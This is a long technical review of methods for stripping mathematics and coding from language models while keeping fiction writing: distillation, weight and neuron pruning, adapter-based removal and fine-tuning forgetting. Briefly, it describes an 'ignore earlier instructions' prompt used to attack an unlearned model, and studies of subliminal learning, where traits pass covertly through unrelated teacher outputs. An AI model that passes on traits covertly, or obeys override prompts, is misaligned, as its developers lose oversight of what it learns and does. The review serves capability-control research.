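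Lee and colleagues attribute Gemma's incomplete recovery to too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion used in Gemma's pretraining. In the small models, repairing the damage from an α of 0.6 took about 20% of the pretraining data for arithmetic and 35% for language. For Gemma, those shares would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used. Their explanation is plausible, but these results don't show whether a large model would recover fully. Fiction might also recover more slowly than MMLU scores, since writing a novel depends on many abilities that multiple-choice questions do not test.

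A related method, *DUET*, skips the unlearning step and distils a teacher prompted to avoid a subject. *DUET* (2026) reports a test with 500 questions about Harry Potter and an extra prompt to ignore earlier instructions. The prompted teacher went back to answering, but the distilled model did not. This shows that distillation can turn an instruction into lasting behaviour. However, a prompt is a much weaker attack than fine-tuning, so the result does not show that the distilled model had lost the knowledge.

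### Distillation compared with pruning

A developer who only wants a small, cheap fiction model may do better with pruning. Michaud and colleagues compared four ways to make a small specialist model: training from scratch, distilling a general model, pruning with a group lasso penalty, and pruning neurons first and then retraining.

The paper's simpler test used images of handwritten digits. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. Each specialist had to recognise only the even digits, with at least 97% accuracy. For networks of the same size, both forms of pruning needed fewer training examples than distillation or training from scratch. Pruning could also produce smaller networks. Distillation and training from scratch could not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

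The other test was predicting Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and trained it further on Python. For comparison, they trained new models of various sizes from scratch and distilled others from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The pruned models reached a given loss with far less data than the models in either comparison group. The researchers call this finding tentative, partly because they did not adjust the training settings for each model size.

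The pruned model had a head start because it inherited pretrained weights. The comparison counts only the data needed after that pretraining, which is fair for a developer who already has a general model. But the weights that survive pruning also make relearning fast. Michaud and colleagues did not test any skill outside the narrow task, so their Python specialist may have kept much of its ability to write English, and their network for even digits may have kept much of what it needs to read odd ones.

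The way to make a good fiction model with the least compute is therefore likely to be a poor way to remove mathematics. Lee and colleagues' experiments show the same conflict, since UNDO became more robust only as it destroyed more of what the teacher had learned and used more compute to rebuild it.

### Could stories carry mathematics?

Distilling on fiction alone may not leave mathematics behind, because of an effect called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published a later version of their work in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarises their best-known experiment, in which a prompt told a teacher model to love owls and the teacher then wrote sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect appears mainly when the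 teacher and student start from the same model.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this happens. Chauhan and Shah (2026) state it in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*: if the student and teacher began with the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average.

The core of the argument is short. Let both models start at weights θ₀, and let training move the teacher by a small amount εΔ. Now give both models a story. Their outputs differ by approximately εJΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights move by

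δ = ηε JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's direction is

Δ · δ = ηε ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that if the overlap is positive, a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher. If the teacher took a small step to reduce its loss on mathematics, the student's step tends to reduce that loss too, even though the student trained only on a story.

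A model with two weights, u and v, illustrates the effect. Suppose its story output is u − v and its mathematics output is 2u + v, and a higher mathematics output is better. The teacher takes one training step on mathematics. The student then trains only to match the teacher's story output.

| Model | u | v | Story output | Mathematics output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
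| Teacher after training on mathematics | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 3.50 |
| Student after matching the story output | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 3.05 |

The student has gained a tenth as much in mathematics as the teacher. A student with different starting weights is not guaranteed to improve. If it started at u = 1.20 and v = 0.80, matching the teacher's story output would again take it to u = 1.05 and v = 0.95, but its mathematics output would fall from 3.20 to 3.05.

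The theorem covers a single small step, but real distillation takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the effect lasts over many steps, using an experiment devised by Cloud and colleagues. Each network had one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only on images of random noise to match the teacher's three spare outputs. It still recognised 55.3% of digits on average across 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

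Each step did little to improve digit recognition, because the direction that reduced the distillation loss was almost at right angles to the direction that improved digit recognition. The two had a small positive overlap on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from every step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, and the student still matched the spare outputs just as well. A gentler method, which held the student close to its starting outputs early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49.0%. A developer could try the first method with mathematics by computing at each step which change would improve the student's answers to a set of problems, then removing that part of the update. Nobody appears to have tested this on fiction.

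### How far the effect reaches

Two findings by Chauhan and Shah suggest that the effect depends on the teacher and student staying close to a common starting point. When they trained teachers at higher learning rates, the teacher's weights moved too far from the start and the student's accuracy dropped to chance, even though the teacher still recognised about 95% of digits. When they averaged the outputs of teachers with different starting weights, the student's accuracy fell from 64.3% with one teacher to 34.8% with two and 19.8% with five.

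A language model's weights move a very long way during pretraining. A student that starts from new random weights has neither the teacher's starting point nor anything close to its current weights, so the theorem gives no reason to expect mathematics to pass through stories. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adds another reason for doubt. Its theory and experiments indicate that random noise carries a hidden skill better than structured data, because noise activates more of the network. Stories are highly structured. But the researchers also found that more skill passes when the student matches more outputs, and a language model's soft targets contain a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

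The evidence from language models is mixed. Blank and colleagues argue that the student model usually learns a steering vector, a single direction added to its internal activity, and that it does not pick up traits that no such vector captures. Such a vector might capture a fondness for owls, but almost certainly not the ability to solve equations.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found that skills can also pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. They trained a teacher to count how often a letter appears in a list of words, then collected its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, with anything about counting or spelling removed. A student trained on those answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another student, trained in a similar way on answers from the untrained model, did not improve. The best steering vector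 they could find reached only 48.8% and failed completely on counts higher than those in its training data, where the student still got 11.1% right.

The student could already count letters, though weakly. Dubiński and colleagues also tried to pass on a new skill, predicting the outputs of a small random network from four input numbers. The teacher's predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in those outputs. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's word lists and general answers accounted for 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. A student that saw only the words the teacher had chosen learned the format of the answers but nothing about their values.

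This is the closest evidence on whether training on fiction could transfer mathematical skill, and it should concern anyone who starts with a pretrained student. A teacher with extra training in mathematics might improve the mathematics of a student from the same base model, even if the student trained only on the teacher's stories. But when Dubiński and colleagues used a student from a different model family, its letter counting did not improve. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for the control.

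All of these language-model students also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that training all the weights stopped animal preferences from passing to the student, and that the preferences usually faded when the prompt differed between training and testing. The digit experiments trained whole networks, so the effect does not always need LoRA. Still, a student trained from random weights would update all of them, and the evidence for the effect in language models is weakest when all the weights are trained.

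The rule about a shared start has exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as a large collection of stories might well do. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also found preferences passing between unrelated models. These exceptions involve traits and preferences, which are much simpler than mathematics.

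The experiments by Lee and colleagues provide some more direct evidence, although they had another purpose. Korean or multiplication was still recoverable from their suppressed teachers. If much of the hidden skill had leaked through the teachers' outputs, the randomly initialised students should have relearned it quickly, but they did not. UNDO is less safe in this respect because its student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher, and repairing the copy might pull its weights back towards those that hold the suppressed skill. This might partly explain why light damage gave weak protection, but Lee and colleagues did not test for it. Chauhan and Shah say that work on distillation-based unlearning has not yet dealt with the problem.

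### Two possible recipes

These results suggest two ways to make a model that can write fiction but cannot do mathematics or write code. A developer could distil a capable teacher into a student using only fiction, or suppress mathematics and coding in the teacher first and then distil on broad text. In both cases the student should start from random weights, because a pretrained student's mathematics and coding skills would be easy to recover even if it perfectly imitated a teacher that lacked them.

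Distilling on fiction alone is simpler because it needs no unlearning, and the developer controls what the student learns by choosing the stories. The student would probably lose nearly all programming and any mathematics beyond what appears in fiction. It would keep some arithmetic, because stories involve ages, debts and train times. A detective story that depends on a timetable gives the student practice in arithmetic, and the soft targets include the probabilities the teacher assigned to other times. A developer could remove such passages, but this would weaken the plots somewhat.

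The greater risk is that the student's writing will suffer. A student trained only on stories would learn about medicine, law or sailing only as far as the stories describe them. It might also miss simpler skills that a general model learns from other text, as the parity networks did when they were trained only on the composite task. The teacher's soft targets would help, but nobody knows how far they can replace training on broader text. Without examples of requests paired with stories, the student could continue a story but not follow a brief.

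Suppressing the skills first and then distilling on broad text should preserve much more of the model's general knowledge. The student would still train on encyclopedias, letters and news reports, where the teacher is competent. On algebra or code, it would learn to copy the teacher's useless predictions. The experiments with Korean and multiplication directly support this approach, at least in small models.

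The success of distillation would depend heavily on the teacher. If the forget set contained only school word problems and Python, the teacher might still know geometry or how to write C, and the student could learn both. If the unlearning were too aggressive, the teacher might predict badly wherever numbers or careful deductions appear, including in stories. A developer should therefore have people judge the teacher's fiction before starting the distillation. Distillation also takes much more compute than ordinary unlearning, because the student needs close to full pretraining, or 60–80% of it with UNDO at its strongest.

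Unlearning before distilling seems better for a developer who wants both good fiction and real removal. Distilling on fiction alone makes more sense if modest stories are enough, or if any trace of programming would be unacceptable. A developer could also combine the two by distilling a suppressed teacher on broad text and then fine-tuning the student on fiction. Fine-tuning can accidentally revive a skill that a model has merely suppressed, but it can't revive algebra in a student that never learned it.

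## Experiments that cut coding or mathematics out of a trained model

Deleting part of an existing model takes much less compute than training a new student from random weights, because it requires no training, only a way to choose what to delete. Several groups have tried this with coding or mathematics. They often cut the unwanted skill's test score to zero or nearly zero while keeping much of the model's performance on general text and multiple-choice questions. But none had anyone judge the edited model's stories, and most did not check whether the lost skill would return with training.

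### Choosing which weights to delete

A capability region is a small set of parameters whose deletion destroys one skill much more than others. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, looked for the region behind coding in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their method starts by estimating how much the model's loss would change if someone set a single weight to zero. If θ is the weight and g is the gradient (the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases), then

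change in loss ≈ −θ · g

Deleting a weight of 0.4 with a gradient of −0.05 would raise the loss by about 0.02. The score for each weight combines these estimates over a large body of text:

score(θ) = Σ_d |θ · Σ_{x in d} g(x)|

Here x is one example and d is a domain, such as all the examples in one programming language. Because the formula takes the absolute value separately for each domain, a weight that helps with one language and hurts with another still gets a high score. A weight can also score highly because deleting it would improve the model's predictions.

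Kum and colleagues scored every weight in the model's layers twice, once on code in ten programming languages and once on Wikipedia articles in six human languages. They defined the coding region as the weights that scored in the top fraction k for code but not for the Wikipedia articles.

| Weight | Score on code | Score on text | Top half for code? | Top half for text? | Deleted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
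| A | 9 | 8 | yes | yes | no |
| B | 7 | 5 | yes | no | yes |
| C | 2 | 6 | no | yes | no |
| D | 1 | 1 | no | no | no |

The method keeps weight A, which matters a great deal for code, because it also matters for text. It removes weight B, even though B matters nearly as much for text as weight C does. The method is therefore likely to do some damage to general language even when it works as intended.

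The choice of general text also determines which weights the method protects. It doesn't protect weights that help with dialogue or suspense but rarely matter in an encyclopedia article. A developer who wanted to keep fiction could easily score the weights on novels and stories instead. The method doesn't protect mathematics either, which suits a developer who wants to remove both mathematics and coding.

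### Deleting the coding region

With k set to 0.5%, the region in Llama-3.1-8B contained about 24 million weights, or 0.3% of the model. Deleting that many weights from anywhere in a model might harm it, so Kum and colleagues also deleted a control set from a fresh copy. The control set had the same number of weights from each part of the network and the same spread of sizes, but did not overlap with the region.

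| Model | Weights deleted | HumanEval (%) | GSM8K (%) | HellaSwag (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.3 |
| | coding region | 0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.3 |
| | control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.4 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 6.3 |
| | coding region | 0 | 32.0 | 80.8 | 7.8 |
| | control | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 13.3 |
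| | coding region | 0 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 21.5 |
| | control | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 14.9 |

All three models failed every HumanEval problem, while the controls lost little of their ability to solve them. HumanEval tests Python, which the researchers had left out of the code used to find the region, so the region must support something that programming languages have in common. Each model had only one attempt per problem, though, so the models might occasionally succeed with more attempts.

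The effect on mathematics varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B lost 78% of its GSM8K score, Mistral-7B lost 41% and Llama-3.2-3B lost 19%. The controls lost 9%, 28% and 7% respectively, so much of Mistral's loss would probably have happened with any deletion of this kind. With k doubled to 1%, the models still scored 13.5%, 30.0% and 49.0%. Removing both skills would require targeting mathematics separately.

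Perplexity shows more damage than the HellaSwag scores do. It rose by 84% in Llama-3.1-8B, 25% in Mistral-7B and 62% in Llama-3.2-3B. After the deletion, the 8-billion-parameter Llama predicted Wikipedia text worse than the intact 3-billion-parameter one. Kum and colleagues treat the edited models as working language models because perplexity less than doubled and HellaSwag scores stayed well above chance. That standard is fair for showing that the deletion was selective, but low for a model that is supposed to write as well as before. The model that lost the most mathematics also had the most general damage, but three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers ran each condition only once.

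### Whole neurons instead of single weights

An earlier attempt on coding deleted whole neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, gave each neuron the score

score(n) = (average activity on code) / (average activity on general text + ε)

where activity means the absolute size of the neuron's output and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, measured the activity of the rest again, and repeated this up to 50 times. Measuring again after each step matters because other parts of a network sometimes take over the work of a deleted part.

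In OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a deletion that reduced accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. A gentler deletion reduced accuracy by about 35% on code and 5% on general text. Accuracy here is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly, so the experiment did not test whether the model could write a working program. A model that has lost a fifth of its accuracy on general text would probably also write noticeably worse prose.

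Skills were easier to separate in some models than in others. The gap between the losses on code and on general text reached 60 percentage points in OPT-1.3B, but only 46 in the similar-sized Pythia-1.4B. Skills were also generally harder to separate in smaller models. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that OPT and Pythia differ because OPT was trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, and Pythia was not. They had expected dropout to make skills harder to separate, because it should encourage a network to keep spare copies of them. The two families differ in other ways, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, developers could make skills easier to remove by training models with dropout.

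Similar skills were also harder to separate. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. This is mildly encouraging for removing code while keeping fiction, since the two have little in common on the surface.

Cutting whole neurons risks breaking the entire model. When Pochinkov and Schoots used a similar method to make Llama 2 less toxic, one small deletion barely affected the model, but a second of the same size raised its perplexity from about 8 to more than 100,000. They suspect that the second deletion removed a few neurons that the whole model depends on. When a skill is removed in stages, testing the model's writing after each stage would help catch this kind of damage.

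### Deleting mathematics

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, introduced a method called MathNeuro that needs no gradients. It only runs text forwards through the model, which takes less memory. Each weight gets the score

score = |W| · ‖X‖

where W is the weight and ‖X‖ is the overall size of the signals that reach it. A weight of 0.1 that receives a signal of 20 scores 2, while a weight of 1 that receives a signal of 0.5 scores only 0.5. The method adds up the scores over 500 mathematics problems and, separately, over 500 examples of something else. It then selects the weights in the top few percent of each layer for mathematics but not for the other task.

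The other task was either RACE, a reading-comprehension test, or MMLU. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, deleting the selected weights destroyed performance on GSM8K. Scores on RACE and MMLU fell about as much as when the same number of random weights were deleted. In Llama-3.2-1B, the selected weights made up only 1.5% to 1.8% of the model and were spread fairly evenly through its layers.

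The method is selective because it compares mathematics with the other task. When Christ and colleagues skipped this comparison and deleted all the top-scoring weights for mathematics, the models lost mathematics and nearly everything else. Most of the weights that are most important for a word problem are also important for reading a passage or answering a question about history, as expected if mathematics builds on language.

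There is good evidence that the selected weights serve mathematics. Weights chosen using GSM8K were also essential for MATH and for MathQA, a multiple-choice test. The weights chosen using two random samples of 100 or more problems overlapped by about 95%. Making the selected weights slightly larger instead of deleting them improved GSM8K scores by 4% to 17%, which would be surprising if they were just fragile parts of the network. However, the researchers tried eight sizes of deletion and reported the best one for each model, so a developer who couldn't compare sizes this way might get worse results.

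The edited model's answers suggest that the deletion could also harm writing. In one problem, Betty has half of the $100 she needs for a wallet, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The original Llama-3.2-1B worked out that she still needed $5. After the deletion, the model kept repeating that her relatives had given her $15 as a gift, a fault that would make a story unreadable. The damage was not general, since the same model wrote a fluent paragraph about a psychiatric diagnosis, and its scores also fell on multiple-choice mathematics, where looping should matter less. But multiple-choice tests like RACE and MMLU would probably not detect a tendency to lose coherence in a long piece of writing.

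### Training a small change that removes a skill

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, did not delete weights at all. They added a small LoRA adapter to the model and trained it to take away one skill. For a question with a correct and an incorrect answer, the main part of the loss is

L = log p(correct) − log p(incorrect)

Training lowers this loss by making the correct answer less probable compared with the incorrect one. A second term penalises the adapter for changing the model's internal activity on ordinary text, and two more keep the adapter's weights small and mostly close to zero.

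The researchers applied this to 24 skills in Llama-3.2-1B, one at a time. The table gives some of the results. The last column is the model's average score across all 24 skills. Before any change, that average was 49.7% and perplexity was 11.1.

| Skill removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Perplexity after | Average across skills after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100 | 0 | 11.1 | 51.6 |
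| Logical reasoning | 93.9 | 51.5 | 11.3 | 46.0 |
| Creative thinking | 30.0 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 46.6 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 94.9 | 56.4 | 12.4 | 37.9 |
| Dialogue | 82.5 | 0 | 13.6 | 41.3 |
| Memory and context | 75.0 | 41.7 | 18.0 | 42.2 |
| Language generation | 100 | 77.8 | 50.6 | 41.5 |

By these measures, removing mathematics did not affect the model's general language. Trying to remove language generation severely damaged general language but left most of the target skill in place. Fu and colleagues explain that generating text relies on broad circuits that many skills share. These results are encouraging for someone who wants to keep writing and remove mathematics, because mathematics is the narrower skill.

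The model's mathematical skill may have been suppressed rather than removed. The paper defines accuracy on the target skill as the share of questions for which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the incorrect one. A model that knew no mathematics would get about half of these right by chance. Unless many of the probabilities were exactly tied, a score of zero means that the model reliably preferred wrong answers, which it could hardly do without some ability to recognise the right ones. The loss function encourages this preference because it keeps falling after the incorrect answer becomes more probable than the correct one.

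Each skill also had only about 20 to 40 test questions, mostly short ones with a single correct word or number as the answer. Coding was not among the 24 skills. In the "creative thinking" test, the model chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, which has little to do with writing a story. The results for common sense and memory may be more relevant, since fiction needs both.

### Code and arithmetic break first

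Experiments with cruder deletions suggest that mathematics and coding are unusually easy to damage. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers to make models faster. They wanted to keep mathematics and coding, but these skills suffered most.

The researchers removed one layer at a time from three models. Removing certain layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval. Scores on XSum, which asks for very short summaries of news articles, mostly held steady, but they fell when the model needed the missing layer to produce stable text of any kind.

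Mathematics and code may have suffered more because they leave less room for error. One wrong digit ruins a solution and one missing bracket stops a program, whereas a summary with a clumsy phrase is still usable. To test whether the underlying skill had suffered too, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only whether the most probable next token was the correct digit. After they removed a quarter of the layers, average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 29%. In a similar test with Python expressions that lacked only their final bracket, one model's accuracy fell by about half. The models had therefore become worse at arithmetic and at tracking brackets, and had not simply accumulated small mistakes over long answers.

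One edited model came fairly close to keeping creative writing while losing mathematics and coding, although the researchers hadn't set out to remove those skills. They removed the last quarter of the layers from Gemma-2-2B and then trained it briefly on general instructions. The model kept 81% of its original score on summaries but only 4% on GSM8K, 12% on HumanEval+ and 3% on a stricter version of MBPP.

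However, removing layers is too unpredictable to rely on. After similar treatment with different training data, Llama-3.1-8B kept 63% of its GSM8K score and 3% of its score on summaries, the opposite of what a fiction writer would want. Some models also began to repeat themselves, and Mistral without layer 24 kept producing rambling text after it had finished a good answer. Summaries are also an easy test of writing because the article supplies the facts and the order of events, whereas a model writing a short story has to invent both and remember them.

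### Whether the skill is gone

Kum and colleagues tested whether deleting the original coding region would still remove coding from modified copies of their models. They modified the copies in seven ways before the deletion. Three were forms of quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, three were forms of light pruning, and one was fine-tuning with LoRA. Across all 21 combinations of model and method, coding fell to zero or close to it, while the controls kept at least 61% of their scores. Because the changes came before the deletion, these results leave open the important question of how easily the deleted skill comes back.

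A developer can therefore find the region once and delete it from several versions of a model. The experiment does not show that the deletion lasts, because the researchers changed the models before deleting the region. In a relearning test, they would have changed the models afterwards.

The same experiments suggest that a capability region is a poor guide to where a skill is stored. When Kum and colleagues searched for the region again in the changed models, they typically found only about 60% of the original weights, and in one case 22%. Repeating the search on an unchanged model gave an overlap of at least 92%. In the model with the 22% overlap, deleting only the weights unique to the old region lowered HumanEval from 53.0% to 13.4%. Deleting instead only the weights unique to the new region lowered it to 6.1%. The two sets had no weights in common, yet deleting either one removed most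 of the model's coding ability. A deletion may therefore stop a model from coding while leaving most of what it uses to code intact, and repairing the damage may be much easier than training the skill from scratch.

Michaud and colleagues' language-model experiments give more direct reason to doubt that careful targeting has lasting effects. To make their Python specialist, they scored each neuron with the estimate Kum and colleagues used, weight times gradient, summed over all the neuron's weights, and removed the lowest-scoring neurons. After moderate further training on Python, the model did no better than one pruned at random. They concluded that the network did not divide neatly into Python neurons and other neurons, or at least that their score did not reveal such a division.

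This is compatible with the results for coding regions. Kum and colleagues deleted individual weights, which allows a much finer cut than deleting neurons, and measured the damage immediately. Michaud and colleagues measured performance after the network had time to recover. The two findings could both hold if the choice of weights determines which skill breaks at first but has little influence on how well training can repair it. If so, training on a few thousand programs might restore coding to a model without its coding region about as quickly as it would repair a model with random damage. Superposition makes this plausible, since much of a skill that is spread over many overlapping parts should survive any small deletion. But the pruning experiment tested only a skill that the researchers wanted to keep, so applying its result to skill removal is still an inference.

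The layer-pruning study by Shrestha and colleagues comes closest to a relearning test. They trained all the remaining weights of three models that had lost about a quarter of their layers, using roughly 54,000 worked solutions that the original models had written for GSM8K's training problems.

| Model | GSM8K before pruning (%) | After pruning (%) | Best score after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
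| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4 | 2.1 | 65.2 |

The third model, Mistral-7B, recovered to only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning, although its training solutions contained many more mistakes. Llama and Qwen regained well over half of their original scores, far too much for pruning to count as removing the mathematics. Their remaining gap was still large, given how closely the training data matched the test. More training does not necessarily close such a gap. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with half its layers removed still could not do simple arithmetic properly after distillation on 94 billion tokens.

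Removing layers may have more lasting effects than deleting scattered weights, because it permanently reduces the number of steps the network can carry out. A weight set to zero is still in the network, and further training can change it. Researchers who keep these weights at zero during testing would therefore underestimate how easily another user could restore the skill. The layer-removal results still can't show whether the mathematics was removed, because the study had no oracle model.

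The other deletion studies did not test relearning. Pochinkov and Schoots left it out because retraining is expensive, though they suspected that pruning would remove a skill more thoroughly than other methods. Testing this would now be fairly cheap. A researcher could locate the regions for coding and mathematics in one model, using fiction as the text to protect, and delete both. Readers could then do a blind comparison of stories by the edited model, the original and a control with as many other weights deleted. Finally, the researcher could test how the edited model relearns mathematics and code, compared with the control and an oracle model of the same size.

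## Experiments that train an existing model further on prose

The simplest way to make a fiction model is to fine-tune a released general model on novels and stories. Training a network on something new often makes it worse at what it could do before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, so the model might lose mathematics and coding without anyone deliberately removing them. The few available measurements suggest that a fiction-trained model keeps much of its mathematical ability. Experiments with other kinds of text suggest that some of the lost ability is only suppressed.

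### What determines how much a model forgets

When a model trains on a story, the algorithm changes the weights to predict that story better and takes no account of anything else. Let g_story and g_maths be the gradients of the model's losses on the story and on a set of mathematics problems. One small training step on the story, with learning rate η, then changes the mathematics loss by about

−η (g_story · g_maths)

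Training on the story slightly improves the model's mathematics if the gradients point in similar directions, worsens it if they point in opposite directions, and barely changes it if they are at right angles. Over thousands of steps, though, the weights can drift far from the values that pretraining had tuned for mathematics, and nothing in the story data corrects the drift.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model will forget. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, under dozens of settings, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks, including HumanEval and HellaSwag. The best predictor was the average KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language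 models and 96% in a small image network. Neither the size of the weight changes nor the number of weights that changed consistently predicted forgetting.

The image network shows why two models can learn the same task and forget different amounts. It had to label a handwritten digit as even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind, so "6" was a correct answer for a picture of a 4. Suppose that only three labels are possible for such a picture:

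| Label | Original network | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Networks A and B both choose an even digit 90% of the time. But A's KL divergence from the original is 0.31 and B's is 0.96, so B has probably lost more of its other skills.

This helps explain why the training method matters. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce fixed examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more probable. For an answer y with probability p(y), the losses are

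supervised: −log p(y), where y comes from the examples
reinforcement: −A(y) · log p(y), where the model wrote y

A(y) is positive for answers that earn more reward than the model's other answers to the same prompt, and negative for those that earn less. Because the model can only be rewarded for things it already sometimes writes, it tends to find a solution close to its starting point. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning left the older skills almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached the same level on the new task but weakened the older skills considerably. Reinforcement learning preserved more because it stayed close to the original model, since supervised training on the closest possible set of correct labels made the image network forget even less.

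By this reasoning, training on human novels should cause more forgetting than training on stories the model might have written itself. A modern model often assigns low probability to a Victorian novelist's sentences, so learning to produce them requires a large change in its outputs.

The learning rate also matters, but a higher rate can either increase or reduce the loss of earlier abilities. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), higher rates made Llama-3.1-8B lose much more of its earlier ability. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found the opposite in short training runs on Qwen3-14B-Base. After one pass through the reasoning data, the model's coding score fell from 37.5% to 34.4% at a low rate but rose to 42.2% at a rate five times higher. A second pass at the low rate raised the score from 34.4% to 38.2%, so a loss measured early in training may be temporary.

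Restricting the update to a few added weights, as LoRA does, does not reliably protect a model's other skills. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used small LoRA updates to teach Llama-2-chat-7B to call software functions. The model's GSM8K score fell from 29.4% to 21.5%, and its HumanEval score fell from 13.4% to 9.8%. The GSM8K drop is stronger evidence, because the HumanEval drop is only six problems out of 164.

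The evidence on the amount of data is less direct. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that models forgot less when their pretraining data had already included a small share of the specialised text, because they needed less aggressive fine-tuning. General models have usually been trained on a lot of fiction, so they may need to change less to learn from novels than from an unfamiliar technical format.

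Forgetting is also hard to limit to one skill. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* compared many fine-tuning settings and found that declines in different earlier skills were highly correlated. If a developer raised the learning rate until a model lost its mathematics, the model would probably also lose general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, both of which it needs to write fiction.

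### The reverse experiment: training on mathematics

Researchers have studied forgetting much more thoroughly in models trained on mathematics than in models trained on stories. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 released models that had received extra training in reasoning. They grouped the tests into mathematics, other reasoning (including coding and science) and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. For each group g, they averaged the relative change in score over its tests:

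ΔR_g = average of (new score − old score) / old score

The transferability index then compares this change with the improvement in mathematics:

TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math

An index of 50 means that the other group improved half as much as mathematics did, in relative terms, and a negative index means that the other group got worse. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, whose indices on the non-reasoning tasks were often negative.

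The released models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. The supervised version learned to reproduce a larger Qwen model's worked solutions that had the right final answer. The reinforcement-learning version wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the answer was right.

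| Test | Original (%) | Supervised (%) | Reinforcement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The supervised model's average relative gain in mathematics was 157% and its average relative loss on non-reasoning tasks was 65%, which gives an index of about −41. The reinforcement model's index was +29.

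The index can mislead, however, because it divides by the gain in mathematics. Another supervised model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, lost less on the non-reasoning tasks (45%) but had an index of −250, since its mathematics had improved by only 18%. An average can also hide the loss of a particular skill. The supervised model in the table lost a quarter of its coding score, but its index for other reasoning was positive because its score on a planning test rose from 10.7% to 68.6%.

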